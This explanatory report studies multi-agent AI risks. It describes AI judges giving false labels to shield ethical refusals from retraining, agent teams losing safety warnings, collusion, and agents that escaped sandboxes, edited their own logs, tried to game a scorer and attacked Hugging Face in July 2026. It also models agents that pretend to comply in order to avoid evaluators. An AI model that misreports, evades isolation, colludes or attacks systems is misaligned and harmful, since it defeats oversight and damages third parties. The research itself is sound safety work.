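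Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, studied a subtler kind of protection. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help run a mass surveillance system. The judges had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The judges also read that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

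With that warning, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the expected effect on training must have caused most of the errors. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused, then labelled it compliant. This behaviour differs from the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues measured, which could arise without any intention to help.

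Clearer instructions helped a great deal. When the researchers specified that an ethical refusal still counted as not following instructions, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label, and Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. In a separate test with the original instructions and an official option to decline, most Claude judges declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts.

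Judges from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of attempts with the original warning. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues had selected refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important. It is unclear whether the Claude judges were protecting another model or values they shared with it. The protected model did nothing in return in these experiments, so the two had no bargain, but the result is as bad for a developer that relies on the judge as if they had one.

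### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Drexler's 2019 report argued that developers can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, and his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument. He means systems that answer questions, such as whether a design is safe, rather than agents with lasting goals of their own. He looks for conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish system. Developers could train the systems in different ways, give each a narrow task, and reward some for exposing the others' errors. If this worked, people could use very capable AI on safety problems without trusting any single system.

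A simple example shows why using many varied systems might help prevent collusion. Suppose 20 systems review a flawed plan. If all of them keep quiet, each gets something worth 10. Any system that reports the flaw gets 1 for certain, and those that kept quiet get nothing. If each of the other 19 systems independently keeps quiet with probability *q*, the expected value of keeping quiet is 10*q*^19, which is more than 1 only if *q* is above about 0.89. With two systems, *q* only has to be above 0.1.

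Critics reply that designers shouldn't expect an incentive scheme to stop 20 systems much smarter than they are from cooperating if all 20 could benefit. Each system could estimate how likely the others are to cooperate and join in when the chance is high enough. In the example, if systems became so good at predicting each other that *q* reached 0.99, silence would be worth about 8.3 and the reward for reporting would be far too small. Agents may also be able to communicate in ways that overseers don't notice. The disagreement is largely about whether systems, as they gain strategic skill, get better at predicting each other faster than developers can make them different.

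Opposed incentives have a similar weakness. Two systems have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their goals are exactly opposed, and developers can't currently set a model's goals that precisely. Systems with quite different goals might both gain from people being unable to shut them down. Either system might instead side with people against the other, but people would be at a disadvantage as allies if AI systems could predict each other's behaviour much better than people could predict it.

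Common training is a more immediate problem. Developers can easily give systems different instructions, but many systems derive from a few base models trained on overlapping text. The experiments suggest that shallow differences may not be enough to prevent collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, a larger and a smaller model colluded about as well as two equal ones; the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. An agent paired with a completely different kind of algorithm barely raised prices. Judge models from other developers also protected Claude's refusals much less than Claude judges did, though the choice of transcripts may explain part of that gap.

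Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing think it applies only to large groups with carefully designed roles. They expect two superintelligent systems to collude in an open-ended contest, such as a debate in which each criticises the other's answers. They have more confidence in tasks where a simple program can check the result. For example, an AI system that suggests steps for a formal proof can slow the search, but it can't make a sound proof checker accept a false theorem, even if it colludes with other systems.

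Many of the questions people most want to ask, such as whether a new model is safe to release, have no such checker. Drexler's conditions also conflict with the cheapest way to build a large group, which is to run many copies of one general model with a shared memory. His argument gives developers a reason to pay for more varied systems, but it doesn't show that the groups they already run are safe from collusion.

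## Why a team of agents can act less safely than one agent

A team of agents can be less safe than a single agent running on the same model, even when every member has the same goal. One cause is *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to check or object less because others might do it. Twenty reviewers can let a flawed plan through even if none of them wants to hide the flaw. Each may see only part of the plan, or assume somebody else is checking the rest.

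The idea comes from social psychology. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had people overhear someone who seemed to be having a seizure. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) reports that 85% of participants intervened when they thought they were alone with the victim, compared with 31% when they thought four others could hear. The figure was 62% with one other witness, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025).

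If witnesses decide independently, the chance that at least one intervenes is 86% with two witnesses (1 − 0.38^2) and 84% with five (1 − 0.69^5), so the extra witnesses would make almost no difference to the victim. Copies of one AI model that always decided alike would be much less likely to help, because if one failed to intervene, they all would.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose a hospital wants a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent divides the work among several coding agents. One writes the code that loads patient records, and another writes the rule for whom to treat. Each tests its own part, and every test passes. The finished program might still send very sick patients home. An agent would notice this only by running the whole program on realistic records, and the manager didn't assign that task to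 any of them.

If an agent notices a problem, its warning may have to pass through the manager's summary before it reaches the coder that can fix it, and that coder may regard the problem as outside its assignment. Developers have good reason to train agents to stay within their assignments, because an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code whenever it has doubts could do a lot of damage. But if every agent stays within its assignment, there may be no agent responsible for fixing a fault in the whole system.

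*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these steps. The study compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the agents wrote consulting proposals for problems, such as raising a bank's profits, similar to those that had led companies to break US federal rules. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Other agents ignored emails from some of those that objected, then stopped writing to them.

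Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the difference between their scores and the teams'. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws a similar conclusion from real cases, including the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

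*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one agent hands work to another. In one example, a reviewing agent notes that a document can't leave the company until security approves it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. In the main experiment, the reviewer spotted the obstacle in all 1,296 trials. The next agent never took the forbidden action when the handoff passed on the finding unchanged, but took it 60.8% of the time when the handoff left the issue for someone else to deal with.

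The researchers designed these handoffs to make the warning easy to lose, so the rate doesn't show how often ordinary teams lose one. When they restored the full warning to one set of weakened handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, so the agents could obey the warning once it reached them as a requirement.

### One manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how much diffusion of responsibility contributes to the difference between teams and single agents. In one task, agents built a sepsis program like the one above, which had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least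 $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the other task, they built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

Either a single agent did the whole task, or a manager divided it among eight coders that couldn't message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points teams scored below a single agent using the same model.

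| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed harmful results, and whether any tried to fix them. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After a statistical model accounted for these three behaviours, the gap was 3.9 points, so the behaviours explained 84% of the original gap. On the news task they explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. Teams noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of runs.

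The 84% figure is limited evidence about causes, because the researchers assigned team designs at random but could only observe whether agents tested and fixed the program. Runs with more testing might have produced safer code for other reasons.

### Which remedies worked

In the most effective remedy, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and shared it with every coder. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with a single agent for comparison.

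| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead made agents more likely to test the sepsis program and fix the problems they found. The specification hardly affected testing, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own part. The lead alone did little on the news task. Combining it with the specification brought teams of most models close to a single agent's score, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points short. In a separate test on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

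Group chat had very uneven effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Shen and colleagues saw one agent approve another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

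Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program also didn't help much on the sepsis task. Each coder could still expect the other seven to do the checking, but a safety lead could not.

### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams all worked for the same principal. When each agent loyally serves a different user, every user can end up worse off.

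Suppose four users share a server that slows down as it gets busier, so each job is worth 120 − *X* dollars to its user when *X* jobs are running. One agent acting for all four would run 60 jobs, 15 for each user. Each job would be worth $60, and each user would get $900. But if each user has a separate agent, one of them can run a 16th job, which lowers the value of every job to $59. Its user then gets 16 × $59 = $944, a gain of $44, while the other three users lose $15 each.

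Every agent has the same reason to add jobs, and they stop only when each is running 24. The 96 jobs are then worth $24 each, so each user gets $576 instead of the $900 they would have got from one shared agent. With *n* users, each gets 4*n*/(*n* + 1)^2 of the shared-agent amount, which is 64% for four users and 36% for nine. More skilled agents wouldn't do any better, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

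Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested AI agents in four settings with shared resources. They compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
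| Budget of AI tokens for research jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Limited time to test code before a release | Value of code released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

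Only some of the behaviour resembled the overcrowded server. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' research jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A more common problem was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

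The clinic's agents often failed to act on information they had. When information about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some cases, but in 80% of those at least one agent eventually had all the information. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was higher than the single agent had achieved without those instructions.

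The personal assistants failed for a simpler reason. Someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs the message wasn't in that agent's context when it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the assistants honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun, although a lead had clearly helped teams that shared a token budget.

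### Comparing stronger and weaker models

Better models sometimes nearly close the gap between single agents and teams. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting task and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, where the newer model made single agents and teams safer by the same amount.

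The improvement on sepsis doesn't seem to have carried over to later models. Srinivasan and colleagues found gaps of 35 to 59 points on sepsis with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their results don't form a single trend. But within the Srinivasan study, the most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Tests of a single agent therefore can't reliably predict how a team will behave.

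The clinic results also give little sign that the gap closes as models become more capable. When information arrived over several calls, dividing the work lowered GPT-5.6-sol's success rate by 36 points and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra's by 25. GPT-5.6-sol teams still succeeded more often, 57% of the time compared with 45%. Perhaps a stronger model's performance has further to fall when no agent sees the whole problem. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the drops were nearly equal, at 14 and 15 points.

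Results from other developers' models are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents with OpenAI's models. But GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the format for sending emails, so teams of these models could hardly show the same pattern as Claude's.

### Attention and incentives

The personal assistants overlook the special request through inattention, so they would see it before ordering if every agent knew everything its colleagues know and had time to think. The agents on the crowded server would still run too many jobs, because their incentives encourage it.

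Some attention failures become less common as agents become more capable. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that weaker sub-agents often left out warning signs that a strong agent reported when it read the material itself. Using sub-agents as strong as that agent largely removed the problem. But an agent also has to look beyond its own assignment, and Mythos Preview's result on the sepsis task suggests that capable agents don't always do this.

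Agents in a team can also have less incentive to check for failures. Suppose checking lowers an agent's payoff by 1, while an unnoticed failure lowers every agent's payoff by 10. An agent working alone will always check. In a team of nine, each agent would prefer that another did it. If they all skip the check with the same probability *q*, skipping and checking give the same average payoff when 10*q*^8 = 1, or when *q* is about 0.75. All nine then skip the check about 7.5% of the time (*q*^9). Better reasoning wouldn't change this, but an operator could make checking one agent's job.

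Agents working for different users may not share an operator. In the code-release setting, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 97% of the best possible result when they had a lead and everyone knew the release manager's priorities. This worked because agents accepted that their own user's code might miss the release, much as the losing agents in the turf war experiment yielded, but a user might prefer an agent that wouldn't accept this. On the crowded server, a limit of 15 jobs per user would give everyone $900, but only if somebody had the authority to set it and could enforce it.

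## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the experiments on teams, researchers chose which agents would work together, but in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart found one another and formed a group on their own. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the group. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, but relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer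 technical report describes in full.

### The test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. The test's designers didn't intend this, but estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

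OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and let some of them run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

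The sandboxes could all access one shared service that supplied software. The agents used weaknesses in shared systems to get around their isolation, and some later altered parts of the records of their own actions.

### From a request for help to an organised group

Agents had been leaving each other notes in this service since May. The first known request came during a training run, when an agent that needed a missing file asked whether any other agent had it. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using such notes in late May. Other staff found the notes on 27 June after a security alert, but decided that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the service, and the rebuild incidentally erased the notes. The managers handling the outage didn't understand how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7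 July.

The following evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed signs of other agents and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

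This mistake gave agents with different tasks the same problem of making a shortcut look like a real solution. A method that worked for one agent would probably work for all of them, and one agent's success took nothing from another. The agents in Anthropic's turf war experiment had the opposite incentives, because only one of them could get the programming language it wanted.

The board also let agents pass on unfinished work. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Over the next few days, the newcomer sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Many agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received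 work that originated with the newcomer.

The group didn't depend on a single leader, however. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into specialised jobs. The board also remained after many of the agents that had used it were gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

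### Rules and sacrifices

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that several agents needed disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

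Some customs spread by imitation. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent created one about five hours later, apparently without copying the first, and this time others began to copy it.

The group also ran experiments that could ruin the task of the agent conducting them. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't learn how the scorer treated that answer. But it could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards, which would help only the other agents. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

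Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen their flags through the shortcut and expected the scorer to disqualify them. They called such agents "poisoned". Suppose a poisoned agent believed it had a 1% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The experiment would reduce its own expected passes by 0.01 and increase the others' combined expected passes by 0.5, which is worthwhile for an agent that cares about the others' success.

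Recruiters sometimes pressed agents that hesitated. One told a reluctant agent that it was poisoned anyway and should "please honor commit". Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its own chance, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. But the agent that had proposed these experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting it, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

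Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents benefiting from the shared work without contributing to it. In the experiments on teams, by contrast, agents often left checks to their teammates. The agents in the incident may have contributed readily because they wanted the same result and could see what others were doing. Their training in collaboration may also have helped.

### Joining the attack

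On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning, it found a way to read private data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and code.

Reports of the incident sometimes confuse the number of attackers with other counts:

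| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched by OpenAI for the test | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board from 8 to 13 July | About 1,200 |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack and active when it began | 533 |
| Took part in the attack at some point | About 700 |

More than 90% of the 533 agents, or at least 480, quickly joined the attack. The remaining attackers were other users of the board, such as agents that arrived later. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) mistakenly gives 533 as the number of attackers. It also says that around 50 agents declined to join, but agents that didn't join might have been busy with something else or have stopped running.

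Some agents refused. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called this "clearly unethical", and decided not to take part. Many more recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without permission. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission.

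The group enforced a few limits. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using systems without permission, so an agent can follow one ethical rule while breaking others.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found none. In three to six cases, an agent considered telling someone but didn't try. Some thought it wasn't their task, some saw no easy way to reach a person, and others raised their concerns on the board as if it were the proper authority. Diffusion of responsibility may have contributed, but the agents also lacked an obvious way to report a problem.

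Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including the 11 most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

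### Poor coordination and an imaginary obstacle

The group often coordinated badly. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed its work despite its request to hold off. A third complained that a colleague's automatic updates kept blocking its jobs and that the colleague had ignored its requests to pause.

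Bad information also spread. Agents tried to predict when their virtual computers would restart, and some announced patterns based on only a few restarts. One agent persuaded others to speed up their plans ahead of an expected wave of restarts that didn't come.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The group responded by adding digital signatures, which let readers check who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

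By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. But they think the group reached several intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long run. The clearest example is the information about scoring that agents sent back after their own runs had ended.

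Because the activity stopped suddenly on 12 July, it is unclear whether the group would eventually have succeeded, but the obstacle it was trying to overcome didn't exist. By OpenAI's account, the work did not improve the agents' scores. Even with more than a thousand members, the group acted on a false belief about the scorer, and the volunteers risked their tasks because of it. Similar agents are prone to correlated failures like this one, although these agents also passed the belief to one another directly.

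### Stealing answers or learning about the scorer

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The METR and Redwood investigators disagree. They told Fortune that the agents already knew how to produce the flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

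To study motives, the investigators had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
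| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both disputed motives. When the AI system had to choose a main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could have wanted records of earlier attempts in order to learn about scoring. The scorer explanation is still more convincing, because most agents already had the correct flag. OpenAI partly accepts this explanation in its shorter post, which says that concern about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had found their flags.

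The distinction affects what would have prevented the attack. Removing solutions from the internet wouldn't have stopped agents that were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. Telling them that no one would check their methods might have stopped the attack, but they could then have submitted false solutions and made the model look more capable than it was.

Leech and Fraser interpret the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials as seeking power. This goes further than the evidence, since an agent might want a password only as a means to its immediate goal. Hugging Face lost control of its credentials in either case, so the distinction wouldn't have mattered much to the company.

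### Impossible tasks and training to cooperate

The impossible tasks clearly contributed. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. One of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. OpenAI concludes that its agents rarely gave up, and that they turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

But an impossible task wasn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 impossible ones, several times the number that used the board. Many may have had too small a budget to find the board. The agents could also have reported that the task was impossible and stopped, which is what OpenAI says it now trains its models to do.

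Leech and Fraser object to blaming the incident on a bad test. They argue that if impossible tasks reliably cause this behaviour, designing any very hard test becomes risky, because nobody may know beforehand whether every task has a solution. Ordinary work has the same problem, since a company might ask an agent to recover a file that no longer exists.

Training probably explains part of the cooperation. OpenAI teaches some models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool. When it reviewed the internal model's training, it found rare cases in which agents without this tool had improvised ways to communicate. Training then reinforced the behaviour, and the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one training run. OpenAI thinks the agents had generalised from training in which collaborating was useful.

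The agents therefore had some preparation for organising themselves, but their training in collaboration was meant for agents working on the same task, with a tool that OpenAI provided. In July, agents with different tasks created their own channel and then added coordinators, recruiters and signatures. Comparing this model with an equally capable one that had no training in collaboration would show how much the training mattered, but nobody has published such a comparison.

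### A problem with tests or a more general one

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from other agents. When OpenAI later repeated the test with its products' instructions and surrounding software, models tried to compromise infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often. This is good evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

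A lower rate of rule-breaking per agent may give less protection when there are many agents. In July, one agent's request for help started the main board, and one agent's discovery drew hundreds into the attack. If OpenAI tested each agent separately, the result doesn't show what an agent with the safer instructions would do after finding hundreds of others already breaking the rules.

The behaviour also appeared outside the cybersecurity test. During training in May, an agent that couldn't finish a spreadsheet task without the internet tried to get around its isolation. Four days later, an agent whose task depended on a missing scientific file made the first request for help. Wijk and colleagues add that people have reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents. But the tasks in May were also graded exercises that the agents couldn't complete as intended, so they support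 the fairly narrow conclusion that these models were prone to break rules when pursuing a high score they had no legitimate way to get.

Leech and Fraser find this explanation plausible but not reassuring, because an agent that cares only about its score can still do serious damage. The investigators found no case in which an agent decided that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. They say the instructions made clear that only the specified flaw was allowed, but OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt, so it is harder for outsiders to judge how the wording affected the agents.

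### Evidence about capability

The case shows that agents available in mid-2026 could form a working organisation without a human planning it and use it to break into a real company's systems. Greater capability made this harm possible in the sense that less capable agents would have had trouble finding the security flaws, and probably also keeping such large projects going for days.

It is much less clear whether each further improvement in capability would make such an incident more likely. The internal model accounted for most of the activity even though it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its unusual training might explain this, but we can't compare the two models' tendencies to join without knowing how many agents ran on each.

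OpenAI's most useful comparison is between agents given different amounts of compute for reasoning. Agents with more compute were more likely to use the board. Better reasoning may have helped them find it, but they also had more time to come across it and to get stuck on an impossible task.

OpenAI developed all the agents, gave most of them the same model, and tested them with fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents from several developers might have had more trouble understanding one another, or been less willing to risk their own tasks to help each other. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often ordinary agents would form such a group, but it does show that agents in separate sandboxes can still act together.

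## Competition, selection and the gradual loss of human influence

The agents in the July incident organised themselves within days. Over months and years, the mix of agents in use also changes, because companies copy the agents that make money and drop the others. This can spread harmful behaviour even if nobody wants it and no agents conspire. Some researchers think the same competition could eventually leave people with little say over economies and governments that no longer need them.

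### How selection works

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten keep going and come home with a catch, so some of the 90 captains may well ignore the next warning. A company that sees a rival earning more with less scrupulous agents has the same reason to make its own agents less scrupulous.

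The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Unequal success: some kinds spread faster than others.

AI agents can meet all three of these conditions, none of which requires genes or intentions. Companies give agents different training and instructions, base new agents on old ones, and buy more of the agents that work well.

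Suppose 10% of the agents in a market are initially unrestrained, meaning that they break rules when doing so benefits them, and the ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents grows by 10% each round. The ratio starts at 1/9, so after *n* rounds it is 1.1^*n*/9. It passes 1 when *n* is greater than ln 9/ln 1.1, or about 23.05, so unrestrained agents are a majority after 24 rounds. After 48 rounds they make up more than 90% of the population.

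The size of the advantage affects how soon unrestrained agents become the majority much more than their starting share does. If only one agent in 1,000 were unrestrained at first, unrestrained agents would still become the majority in 73 rounds. With an advantage of 1% per round, they would need 221 rounds even if they started at 10%.

A penalty can reverse the result. If the market's operator removes 15% of the unrestrained agents in each round, their relative growth becomes 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935, and after 24 rounds they make up only about 2% of the population. Any penalty above 9.1% (1 − 1/1.1) makes their share decline. If the operator catches only half of them, the penalty on those it catches must be twice as large.

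### Why harsher penalties can fail

An operator can also penalise the wrong agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an evaluator that misjudges 10% of the agents it examines and slows the growth of any it considers selfish. Serving people reduces an agent's growth by 10%. An agent can instead avoid the evaluator's penalty completely by pretending to serve people, which reduces its growth by 15%, or by spreading outside the evaluator's reach, which reduces it by 20%.

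The table shows how fast each kind grows, as a percentage of the growth of a selfish agent that nobody penalises.

| Penalty | Openly selfish | Genuinely compliant | Pretending | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfishness is still worth the risk. Above it, mistaken penalties harm honest agents so much that pretending works better. With these numbers, halving the evaluator's error rate would remove the upper limit, so more accurate evaluation would help more than harsher punishment.

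Greater capability could work against the evaluator, though. If agents became better at pretending, so that the disadvantage of doing so fell from 15% to 11%, no penalty would make compliance the most successful strategy. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

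Good behaviour can also fade once the penalties end. Suppose serving people reduces an agent's growth by 5% in each generation, and people treat helpful and selfish agents alike. Over 50 generations, the ratio of helpful to selfish agents falls by a factor of about 13 (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). If developers train and release a new generation every six months, 50 generations take 25 years.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

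Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, because competition will make selection a powerful force in AI development and selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here describes what an agent does, whatever its intentions. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring of its own, so the behaviour spreads without any lion planning it.

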